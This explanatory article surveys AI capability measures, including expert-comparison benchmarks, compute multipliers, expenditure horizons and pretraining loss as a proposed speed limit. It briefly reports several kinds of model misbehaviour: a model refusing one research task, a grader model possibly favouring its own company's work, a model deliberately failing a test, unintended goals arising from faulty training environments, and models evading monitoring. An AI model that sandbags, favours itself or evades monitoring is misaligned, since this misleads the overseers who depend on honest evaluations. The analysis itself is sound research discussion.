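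Other members of the same occupation then graded the results. Each saw the request, the files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, and ranked the deliverables. Every model attempted each task three times, and three people graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour, so the total is about a year of full-time work for one person. Patwardhan and colleagues admit that graders could sometimes guess which company's model they were reading. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

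### How far the professionals agreed

Agreement between two graders comparing the same pair of deliverables averaged 71%. A grader's verdict H is 1 if they prefer the model's work, 0 if they prefer the human's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement is 1 − |H₁ − H₂|, so it is one half when one grader picks a winner and the other calls a tie.

That is less impressive than it looks, because two people tossing coins would agree 50% of the time. If we ignore ties and assume that every comparison has a right answer, 71% agreement means that each grader finds it about 82% of the time. A model whose work was always better than the professional's would then win only about 82% of its comparisons. The real limit is probably higher, because graders agree more when the two deliverables differ more in quality. (They agreed most about the weakest models.)

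OpenAI also trained a model to grade the work, and it agreed with people 66% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues describe this as only five points below the human figure. Measured from the 50% expected by chance, the grader's margin is about three-quarters of the human one. The grader also agreed less with people about the work of OpenAI's stronger models, possibly because models tend to rate their own output more highly.

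Style matters to professionals too. Claude Opus 4.1 did best on appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 did best on accuracy. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its formatting thoroughly, among other things, its win rate rose by five percentage points, or about 35 points on the Elo scale. At least some of this preference for style is reasonable rather than biased, since a client who pays for a presentation wants it to be readable.

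In the published results from October 2025, graders rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons, the highest figure of any model. GPT-5 won outright in 39.0% of comparisons, and GPT-4o, released 15 months earlier, won outright in 12.5%. Those models are now far behind the best ones, so the figures are useful as a starting point for a trend but provide little evidence of how today's models compare with professionals.

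### What happens near 100%

GDPval's win rate cannot exceed 100%, although Patwardhan and colleagues say that the benchmark has "no upper limit", unlike tests that saturate. Converting the win rate to Elo removes the ceiling, but small changes in win rate near 100% then become very large Elo leads.

Win rates can also be converted into time saved. Suppose a professional asks a model to do a task, reviews the result, and does the whole job personally if it isn't good enough. With w as the win rate, the expected time is:

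model's time + review time + (1 − w) × professional's time

On the 220 tasks, the professional needs 404 minutes and a review takes 109. GPT-5 takes only about four and a half minutes, so it is 90 times faster than a person before anybody checks its work. With its 39% win rate, the total comes to 360 minutes, and the professional works only 1.12 times faster than alone. GPT-4o's low win rate would make the professional slower. Here is the same calculation for other win rates, with GPT-5's speed:

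| Win rate against professionals | Elo lead | Speed-up for the professional |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | −191 | 0.97 times |
| 50% | 0 | 1.28 times |
| 75% | 191 | 1.88 times |
| 90% | 382 | 2.63 times |
| 99% | 798 | 3.44 times |
| 100% | no limit | 3.56 times |

Raising the win rate from 90% to 99% adds more Elo points than raising it from 50% to 90%, but it increases the speed-up by less. The speed-up cannot exceed 3.56 because someone still has to spend 109 minutes on the review.

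Someone who wanted to use the work without reviewing it would care most about the failure rate, which falls by nine-tenths when the success rate rises from 90% to 99%. In a July 2026 survey of capability metrics for METR, Tom Cunningham suggests counting "nines" of reliability for such cases, so that 90% is one nine and 99% is two. This scale still doesn't distinguish minor failures from serious ones. When experts looked again at the tasks GPT-5 had lost, they rated most of its work usable or better, but about 3% of it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong.

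Performance near the top of any of these scales is also hard to measure. With 220 tasks, one percentage point is about two tasks, and disagreement between graders could easily hide a difference that small.

Patwardhan and colleagues' solution is to replace the professionals' deliverables with those of a strong model once the professionals start losing too often. If the new opponent beats people 75% of the time and a later model beats the new opponent 75% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that the later model would beat people 90% of the time. This allows the ranking to continue, but errors accumulate with each new opponent. It also works only as long as graders can tell which of two excellent pieces of work is better.

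### Designing experiments

Comparisons with experts can also measure research taste, the judgement AI researchers need to pick a problem, choose experiments and interpret the results. Most tests of AI research can't separate taste from skill at writing and running code. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the two by giving the model a fixed problem and dividing the work between two agents.

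The model under evaluation, called the Researcher, describes experiments in words but can't write or run code. The Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports what happened. Two monitoring models check that the Researcher doesn't dictate code and that the Coder doesn't offer advice. Human experts direct the same Coder, so differences in results should come mostly from which experiments people or models choose and what they conclude from them.

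The eight tasks are secret, but Jaffe and Sherburn describe one they didn't use. The Researcher gets about five billion tokens (words or parts of words) of messy web text in nine languages, and chooses 500 million of them to train a small language model. The score is how well that model predicts clean text, averaged over the languages. A sensible first experiment gives every language an equal share, about 55 million tokens. But there are only 12 million tokens of Zulu, so the model would train on the same Zulu text more than four times. The Researcher has to find out whether repeating the Zulu text helps more than adding new German or Japanese text.

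Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 researchers with relevant experience, at least two for each task, and paid them to read up on the field before starting. The best human attempt at each task became the expert baseline. Each model's score on a task was the average of its six attempts, which is a tougher standard than counting only the best attempt, as was done for the humans.

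### What "2.3 times as efficient" means

If the expert's final score takes 40 hours of computing and a model reaches the same score after 20, the model's compute multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If a model never reaches the expert's final score, the comparison uses the model's final score instead. A model that spends all 40 hours reaching a score that the expert reached in 10 has a multiplier of 10/40, or 0.25.

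Claude Opus 5.5 came first with a multiplier of 2.3, so it typically needed about 17 hours to match what the best expert achieved in 40. The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. It is wide because a model's multipliers on different tasks often vary by orders of magnitude, and there are only eight tasks. (Opus 5.5 refused to do one of them.)

Opus 5.5's final results averaged 1.14 on a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the expert's scores 1. It can be 2.3 times as efficient as the expert without its results being 2.3 times as good, because progress slows down during a project. If every doubling of computing time added 0.1 to the score, being 2.3 times as efficient would raise the final score from 1 to about 1.12.

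These two measures use data from the same runs but suggest different rates of progress. The compute multiplier of leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. Final scores doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no statistically significant change of pace.

Jaffe and Sherburn's results suggest why. Between OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5.2, final scores rose from 0.22 to 0.70 and the compute multiplier rose fourfold, from 0.07 to 0.28. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, final scores rose proportionally much less, from 0.70 to 1.14, but the multiplier rose eightfold. As models approach the experts' best scores, they reach the stage where experts need many hours for a small improvement, so each small gain in score saves a lot of compute.

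A company that is short of chips cares about the saving in computing, so for that company the faster growth is real. The growth is weaker evidence that models' judgement itself began to improve faster in December 2025.

Changing the measure can reverse the order of two models. Jaffe and Sherburn tested a version of Claude Opus 5.0 that had to keep thinking between experiments. This version had a slightly lower compute multiplier than Opus 5.5 (2.11 against 2.30) but better final scores (1.29 against 1.14). The intervals overlap, so it is uncertain which has better taste.

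Dividing the work between two agents doesn't seem to have distorted the results much. Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 when it directed the Coder and 0.80 when it did everything itself.

The clean scoring probably matters more. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule, so models had to work out how to measure progress, as researchers usually do. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Humans didn't try this version and might have slowed down just as much.

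The models also came up with nothing very original. Another model classified none of their 540 final submissions as containing a newly invented component. The human submissions contained none either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little for people or models to show much originality. TasteVal also doesn't cover choosing which problem to work on, where good judgement may matter most.

### How the budget changes the ranking

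TasteVal gives models and experts the same computing time, but the experts' runs cost far more. An average Opus 5.5 run cost $282, including the chip, while an average human run cost $9,123, mostly in salary. With the human budget, about 30 times as large, the model could have done more thinking or made many attempts and kept the best.

Cunningham's survey treats this as a general problem with capability scores, because any single number reflects one feature of a curve that shows how well a model or person does at each level of spending. He thinks that on most current tasks, agents' curves rise quickly and then flatten while people's keep climbing, so agents do better at low budgets and people do better at high ones.

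The next table shows how this can affect a ranking. The human column assumes that each 1% improvement to a program costs $2,500 of skilled labour. The two agents are invented.

| Budget | Human | Agent A | Agent B | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.5% | Agent A |
| $2,500 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.9% | Human and Agent A |
| $10,000 | 4.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% | Human |

Agent A looks better than Agent B with a $1,000 budget and worse with a $10,000 budget. Spending $1,000 on Agent A ten times doesn't produce ten times the improvement, because later runs tend to find the same easy gains.

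In another article for METR (2026), Cunningham and three colleagues propose summarising such curves by the expenditure horizon, the budget at which humans catch up with the agent. Like other single numbers, the horizon leaves out most of the curve. Agent A's horizon is $2,500 and Agent B's is about $1,750, even though B is the better agent for anyone with $10,000 to spend.

They tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The $2,500 in the table is their rough estimate of what a 1% improvement costs there, based partly on interviews with two regular contributors. They then gave agents more than $10,000 to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when the researchers remeasured the final programs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. The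 horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000.

An expenditure horizon exists only if humans eventually catch up. Jaffe and Sherburn plot scores against spending for four TasteVal tasks. On all four, Opus 5.5 did better than the experts for less money, and the curves never crossed within the budgets tested. Cunningham's survey notes that it is still useful in such cases to ask how many times as much a human would have to spend to reach the same score. TasteVal's compute multiplier is a ratio of this kind, with computing time in place of money.

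Opus 4.8 took part in both experiments. On TasteVal, its final scores matched those of the best experts, and each run cost an average of $190 in model use, plus the cost of the chip. On the speedrun, humans overtook it at a budget of a few thousand dollars at most. The experiments differ in many ways. They ran the agents with different software, and METR thinks the speedrun's was inefficient. People had also broken the speedrun record dozens of times already, whereas TasteVal's problems were new and had no published solutions. METR considers it plausible that agents can do well on textbook problems but still be unable to improve programs that experts have worked on for years.

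## Prediction error as the scale: pretraining loss

Developers of language models also have a measure that, unlike those described so far, doesn't depend on people to write tasks or decide what counts as a good result. They give a model text it has never seen and check how well it predicts each next word. In November 2026 OpenAI published the results for 13 of its models and suggested that AI companies use this measure to agree on limits to AI development.

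### From probabilities to a score

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. Developers then train the resulting base model further, largely through reinforcement learning, to follow instructions and solve problems. Pretraining loss is a score for the base model, so later training doesn't affect it.

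Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. Take each token in the text, look up the probability the model gave it after reading everything before it, and take the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The average over all n tokens is the loss, also known as log-perplexity:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here are some invented probabilities for a scrap of code:

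| Actual next token | Probability the model gave it | −ln(probability) |
|---|---|---|
| `return` | 80% | 0.22 |
| `total` | 40% | 0.92 |
| `/` | 25% | 1.39 |
| `count` | 50% | 0.69 |

The average is 0.80. Undoing the logarithm gives e^(−0.80) = 0.45, so the model typically gave the right token a 45% chance. This 45% is a geometric mean, like the one METR uses for people's times on a task. A lower loss means better predictions, and confident mistakes raise the loss a lot. If the model had given the division sign a probability of 1% instead of 25%, its loss would have doubled.

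In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) treats predicting text and compressing it as the same task. A program that can predict text can store it in less space by using short codes for likely tokens and long codes for unlikely ones. With the best possible code, a token with a 50% chance takes one bit and a token with a 25% chance takes two. A loss of 0.80 is about 1.16 bits per token.

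### Why loss outlasts most tests

Once a model answers a benchmark question correctly, its score on that question can't improve. Its loss still improves if the probability it gives the correct next token rises from 45% to 46%, and a few files of code contain thousands of tokens to measure this on. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that loss has held up as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

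Even a perfect model would have some loss, because nobody could be certain, for example, what a programmer will name a variable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki names this unknown floor as one of four problems with his proposal. The floor affects how impressive an improvement looks. If it were 0.65 on some text, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would cover more than half of the remaining distance. If it were 0.30, the same fall would cover about an eighth.

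Two loss values are comparable only if both models predicted the same text, since some texts are much more predictable than others. The models also need to divide the text into tokens in the same way, or researchers have to correct for the difference. Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a 1,000-character file, and the logarithms add up to 210 for each. One model splits the file into 250 tokens and the other into 350:

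| | Tokens | Loss per token | Loss per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with longer tokens | 250 | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| Model with shorter tokens | 350 | 0.60 | 0.21 |

Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple comparison of pretraining loss would make Anthropic's models look much better at prediction than they are. OpenAI staff replied that correcting for this is easy.

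How a model splits text into tokens could also affect OpenAI's own chart. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for GPT-4o's switch to a new tokenizer, which has about twice as many distinct tokens. If the new tokens are longer on average, each is harder to predict, and GPT-4o's base model could be better than its loss suggests.

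### OpenAI's proposal

Pachocki argues that most of a modern AI system's intelligence comes from pretraining, and that other methods mostly put it to use. If he is right, pretraining loss should give early warning of new abilities, including ones nobody has thought to test. He acknowledges that publishing loss figures helps OpenAI's competitors, but considers shared safety measures more urgent.

OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed set of its own code. This is a good choice because the code isn't public, so models are unlikely to have memorised it. OpenAI has relied on this kind of test for some time. In a discussion quoted in *GPT 4.5*, the team behind that model calls the company's codebase its best held-out data and jokes that a model "is its monorepo loss". (A monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code.)

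Here are the main values from Pachocki's post, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), with the typical probabilities they imply:

| | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that started producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

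The typical probability rose by only ten percentage points between GPT-3.5 and a model that could do original mathematics. Small differences on this scale can therefore be very important, and it is hard to predict which ones will be. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which values. Pachocki himself doesn't know what to expect between 0.68 and 0.70.

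This is partly because loss is an average over every token, whether or not the token matters. In a file of 1,000 tokens, ten might determine whether the program works. If a new model raises its probability for each of those ten from 1% to 50%, its loss falls by 0.039. Another model could achieve the same fall by raising its probability for each of the other 990 tokens by a factor of 1.04, for example from 50% to 52%. The first model is now much more likely to write a working program, but the second is only slightly better at predicting routine code.

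Lewis compares loss to human reaction time, which is related to intelligence but doesn't rise or fall in step with it. Loss has a clear unit and a true zero, but equal drops in loss don't necessarily mean equal gains in ability.

### The break in February 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted OpenAI's data for METR with two straight lines that meet at a break point. The best fit put the break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast.

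A fall in loss of x multiplies the typical probability of the right token by e^x. Each year, that factor is e^0.022, or 1.022, at the slower rate and e^0.156, or 1.169, at the faster one. A model that gives the right token a 40% chance would reach 40.9% after a year at the slower rate and 46.8% at the faster one. Going from 0.76 to the range that Pachocki is worried about would take around three years at the slower rate and five or six months at the faster one.

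METR puts the factor of seven between four and ten, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. A straight line also describes the earlier years poorly. GPT-4's loss was about 0.08 lower than GPT-3.5's, which is nearly as much as the fitted line falls in the whole period before the break. The loss hardly moved after GPT-4. Mowshowitz sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later.

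An acceleration is surprising because researchers' scaling laws suggest that progress should slow down. These are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that relate loss to the amount of computing used in training. A common form is:

loss = E + A / C^α

C is the amount of computing, E is the floor, and A and α are constants. Each tenfold increase in computing removes the same fraction of the remaining distance between the loss and the floor. Suppose the floor is 0.50, the current loss is 0.90, and a tenfold increase removes a quarter of the distance. Three successive tenfold increases then lower the loss to 0.80, 0.725 and 0.669, so the gains shrink from 0.10 to 0.075 and 0.056. If a company increases its computing by the same factor every year, its loss should fall by less each year.

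Better training methods and more computing both lower the loss, so researchers often combine them as "effective compute". For the loss to fall seven times as fast from the same starting point, the logarithm of effective compute has to grow seven times as fast. If effective compute had been tripling every year, it would now have to grow by a factor of 3⁷, or about 2,200, every year. A company seems unlikely to sustain that. Probably the earlier rate was unusually slow, the recent rate includes a one-off gain, or the loss now measures something different.

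### Why the fall may have sped up

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, as the combined result of two years of research. By then, OpenAI also had far more computing power than it had used for its recent base models. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research, and then trained larger models in quick succession.

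The timing fits the catching-up explanation, since gw estimates that about five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, and outsiders think the largest training runs take three or four. GPT-4.5's loss also supports this explanation. This unusually large model came out in early 2025, and Mowshowitz notes that its loss was similar to GPT-5.5's, which came out in 2026. The first part of the recent fall in loss therefore only brought OpenAI's main models to a level the company had reached a year earlier.

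The loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year over the roughly three and a half years after GPT-4. That is a much less dramatic trend, and gw considers catching up the default explanation unless another one is better.

Another possibility is that AI has begun to speed up pretraining research. AI systems do a growing share of the work at these companies, so it would be surprising if they had contributed nothing. But Pachocki expects the big wave of pretraining discoveries to come later, perhaps in 2027. New data should help to distinguish these explanations. OpenAI's loss should soon fall more slowly again if the company was mainly catching up, but continue to fall at the fast rate or faster if AI is speeding up the research. After six months, a loss falling by 0.156 a year would be about 0.06 lower than one falling by 0.04 a year, a difference nearly as large as the step from 0.76 to 0.70.

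Raschka would like to see the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis instead of dates. That version would show how much of the fall came from larger training runs and how much from better methods.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI tests only on code, and developers have been training recent models on more code, so the models may have improved faster at predicting code than at predicting other text. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve, though he notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. The small size matters less because every model predicts the same tokens, so an unusually hard file raises the loss of all of them.

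*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) offers some evidence against Ord's explanation. Ivanov measured open-weight models' loss on code, web pages and other material, using only text that postdates the models' training data. The three sets of results correlated strongly. This makes it less likely that loss on code is misleading in general, but it doesn't rule out a change in OpenAI's own training data.

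Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks the change may be less clear partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The companies used different data, so we can compare the shapes of their curves but not their loss values directly. We would expect this difference in shape if OpenAI was mostly catching up. But Anthropic's curve may also have steepened, which suggests that catching up isn't the whole explanation.

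### What loss misses

Anthropic's curve came with a reply to Pachocki by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main objection to using it as a limit is that it takes no account of reinforcement learning. He gives four OpenAI models as examples, with scores from Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. The figures here come from 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, and from Lorica:

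| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | similar to o1 and o3 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | lower than o3 | 137 |
| o1 | similar to GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | similar to GPT-4o | 149 |

GPT-4o and o3 are about equally good at predicting text, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the index. If the index's points are about the same size as those of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), o3 would score about 85% where GPT-4o scored 50%, even on a benchmark with a slope as shallow as WeirdML's. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which taught o3 to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering.

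Reasoning of this kind doesn't lower the loss, as Pachocki acknowledges. This may be partly because much of the uncertainty in real text comes from arbitrary choices. An hour of reasoning won't help a model predict whether a programmer called a variable `count` or `total`, but it might help it solve a maths problem it would otherwise get wrong.

A more serious problem is that the two measures rank GPT-4.5 and o3 in opposite orders. Stretching or shrinking the loss scale can't fix this. Raschka describes pretraining as giving a model its knowledge and later training as giving it access to that knowledge. On this view, loss is better evidence of what developers could eventually build from a base model, while the index is better evidence of what a finished model can do now.

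### Why the indices showed no break

According to Techkoll, OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster in February 2026, but ECI and METR's own index, MCI, showed no change of pace. This is puzzling if better prediction makes models more capable. The opposite happened in 2024, when OpenAI's first reasoning models appeared. Its loss was nearly flat, but the ECI scores of its leading models began to rise about twice as fast, as nostalgebraist observes in a LessWrong thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*.

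On 5 December 2026 three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed an explanation. Besides predicting text, models differ in how well they use additional output, such as a long chain of reasoning or many steps in a task. Both ECI and MCI let models use output flexibly, so progress in this skill can raise their scores even if the base model barely changes. The balance between the two sources of progress at OpenAI has changed over time. Here is an invented example, with gains in index points per year:

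| | From better prediction | From better use of output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2026 | 2 | 13 | 15 |
| During 2026 | 10 | 5 | 15 |

Prediction improves five times as fast in 2026 as before, yet the total rises at the same rate. Slower gains from the other kind of training would therefore have to roughly offset the faster gains in prediction. This would be less of a coincidence if OpenAI was moving researchers and computing power from one kind of training to the other. The indices are also too imprecise to rule out a modest change in the total's pace over nine months.

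METR published the idea as a research note, which gets less review than its reports, and calls it only a possible explanation. Researchers could test it by building an index from answers that models give without any reasoning. If the hypothesis is right, that index should have risen faster in 2026.

Other explanations are possible. ECI's leading edge includes models from every company, so a change at OpenAI alone might not alter it much. Better prediction may also take time to show up in benchmark scores, because developers have to work out how to train a new base model well. Or the relation between loss and ability may not be linear. Nobody has enough data yet to tell which of these matters most.

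### Limits tied to one number

Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements. They would commit not to cross a limit until they reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to today's tools for monitoring a model's written reasoning. He hopes further limits would follow.

A fixed limit on loss doesn't require an interval scale. To enforce a rule like "no base model below 0.70", a regulator only has to know whether a model's loss is below 0.70, so uneven spacing along the scale makes no difference. A rule about pace, such as a maximum fall in loss per year, would be harder to justify. But even a fixed limit requires a scale that ranks models correctly by danger, and the OpenAI examples suggest that loss can fail to do this. A limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and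 allowed o3, the more capable model.

Ivanov's data give a rough idea of how much a limit on loss would slow progress. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its loss and release date, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same loss, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year. If loss stopped falling, progress would therefore continue at about 52% of that rate, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%.

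That estimate could be too high or too low. The release date stands in for everything else that changed over those 18 months, including any training aimed at the benchmarks, and such training would exaggerate the progress that remains. But companies that couldn't lower their loss would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning, which would speed up progress at a fixed loss. Ivanov isn't sure whether his results apply to closed models.

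Kaplan worries about this shift towards reinforcement learning because he thinks it carries a higher risk of giving models goals that people didn't intend. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, which are practice tasks that reward a model for success, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A limit that pushed companies to rely more on these environments could slow AI progress while making each new model riskier.

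His other objection is that a company could deliberately raise its model's loss while giving up almost nothing. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. Its loss is infinite, because it gives zero probability to a letter that occurs in real text and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, but it could still be extremely capable. A company could do this less obviously by training a model to give a one-in-a-billion probability to a token that makes up 0.5% of the test. This would add about 0.1 to the loss, so a model at 0.66 would appear to be at 0.76.

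Auditors could catch a crude trick like this by inspecting the training data or briefly retraining the model to see whether its loss drops. They would find it harder to judge a company that changed its training method for a plausible reason and ended up with a higher loss. Davidmanheim still thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most other measures, which seems right if the alternative is a test that a finished model could fail on purpose.

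A limit on loss could also let unused progress build up, because researchers would keep finding better training methods that companies could not fully use. If somebody stole these methods, or a company abandoned the agreement, AI could improve very quickly. Larsen and colleagues consider this a serious weakness, although most ways of slowing AI development share it. They would still support the limit if a reasonable third party enforced it, because it would provide some extra time and companies could add to it later. They would prefer a limit that also restricted research into better training methods.

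Alongside loss, Kaplan proposes tracking a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He suggests combining these measures with an idea from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies should wait for a period after training a new model before using internal models that could advance the frontier to develop stronger AI.

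A limit is harder to evade if it uses several measures, especially if crossing the threshold on any one of them triggers it. A company would then have to keep its loss high and also hide what its finished models can do. But there would also be more false alarms, since a flaw in any of the measures could stop a model that posed no special danger.

Replacing loss with a threshold on computing power would have similar problems. According to 凤凰网's account of Kaplan's reply, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most capable, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and many used far fewer. A threshold of 10²⁶ would have missed them, though Kaplan thinks computing power may still be the most important resource in AI research.

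## Comparing model generations: did progress speed up in 2024?

Two of the most widely used charts of AI progress appeared to steepen during 2024. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the best models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by roughly 8 points a year until April 2024 and 16 points a year after that. METR's time horizon had been doubling every seven months, and *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, estimates that it then doubled about every three and a half months. In a year, the horizon would grow 3.3-fold at the earlier rate and about tenfold at the later one.

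The tests changed at about the same time as the models, so both charts could have bent for a reason that has little to do with how capable the models were. Both sources nevertheless treat the agreement between the charts as confirmation that progress sped up.

### Four measures and eight trends

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change of pace in four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of maths benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight trends to each:

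- a single straight line
- two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models
- a straight line with at most one bend, wherever the data suggest it
- five curves that steepen gradually, the most extreme of which reaches infinity on a particular date.

A flexible curve usually fits past data better than a stiff one, even if it is useless for forecasting. Epoch therefore fitted each trend to the data up to a certain date and checked how well it predicted the next six months. It then added one more AI model to the data and repeated the test.

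On ECI, time horizons and maths, separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models fit best overall. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The result held when Epoch prepared the data in different ways, including one that stops frequent releases from looking like fast progress. But on any single measure, several of the gradual curves fit about as well. The evidence that progress accelerated is therefore stronger than the evidence for a sudden break or for any particular growth rate.

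April 2024 is also an odd date for a break, because OpenAI didn't release its first reasoning model, o1-preview, until September. Ho and colleagues note that every model to set a new record on their scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model. *Punctuated Equilibria* attributes the earlier date to a broader shift that included more reinforcement learning. A one-off jump in September could also explain it. Suppose ECI rises by 8 points a year until September, jumps by 3.3 points, and then rises by 16 points a year. If we extend the later line backwards, it meets the earlier line in April. An analyst who fits two lines that have to meet would therefore find a bend in April, even though the trend didn't change until September.

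Forecasts depend on whether progress jumped once or the trend became lastingly faster. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* thinks the 80% horizon stagnated after GPT-4, rose rapidly as developers scaled up reinforcement learning, and returned to its earlier slope after o3. If so, the 2024 speedup made some progress arrive sooner but didn't permanently raise the pace.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits METR's data with two S-shaped curves, one for base models and one for reasoning. In this fit, growth from base models began to slow in November 2024, and growth from reasoning would soon slow too. The paper's forecast stayed close to METR's exponential trend until about July 2026, so only later results can distinguish the two. In METR's November 2026 update, the horizon was still doubling about every 3.6 months, with no sign of a slowdown.

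Of Epoch's four measures, only WeirdML was best fitted by a single straight line. Models get only five attempts to submit working code on WeirdML and can't use outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. Epoch also has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change.

The three measures that showed faster progress mostly cover programming and maths, where software can check the answers. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on other work.

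### The join between old and new tests

A competing explanation is that the trend steepened because people began testing reasoning models on reasoning benchmarks. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, most of them in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning. These benchmarks also separate models more sharply. Their slopes in the ECI equation are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks, or about twice as steep without the penalty that pulls slopes towards typical values.

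Steeper slopes alone shouldn't create a bend in the ECI trend, because the fit allows for them. But the new tests could distort the trend if they also give more weight to reasoning, the skill that was improving fastest. ECI uses a single number for each model's capability, so when reasoning models do well on such tests, the fit may assign those models a higher capability, assign the tests a steeper slope, or do some of both.

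Epoch's other measures are consistent with this. WeirdML has a shallow slope and shows no bend. It is a single benchmark, so the mix of tests can't shift in the same way. MATH Level 5 is the only test from before 2024 in the maths index, and its slope is 30–40% shallower than those of the newer, harder tests. The bend in that index looks smaller than the one in ECI, judging only by eye.

For time horizons, the join would be within METR's suite, between the single-step SWAA tasks and the longer HCAST tasks. If a model's chance of completing a step rises from 90% to 95%, its chance of completing ten steps in a row rises from 35% to 60%, so the same improvement looks much larger on long tasks. The share of METR's tasks that leading models complete does start to rise faster once it reaches about 25%, roughly where SWAA ends and HCAST begins.

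The dates don't fit this explanation very well. GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes in March 2023, far beyond the 30-second limit of SWAA, and its November version's was 3.6 minutes. If ability had risen steadily and only the scale had changed, the horizon should have started growing faster in 2023. METR fits one slope across all of a model's tasks, which could delay the effect of the join, but the delay would have to be about a year.

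Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty was roughly flat for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. This could also have exaggerated the growth in 2024, but if so, growth should have slowed once horizons passed 30 minutes. Instead, the horizon rose from about three and a half hours for GPT-5 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in six months, still doubling about every three and a half months.

### What would separate the two accounts

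The two accounts make different predictions about tests whose content stays the same:

| Evidence | If models really sped up | If only the mix of tests changed |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed set of reasoning questions for models from 2022 onwards | Trend bends in 2024 | Trend stays straight |
| ECI refitted with the same mix of subjects in every period | Keeps most of its bend | Loses most of its bend |
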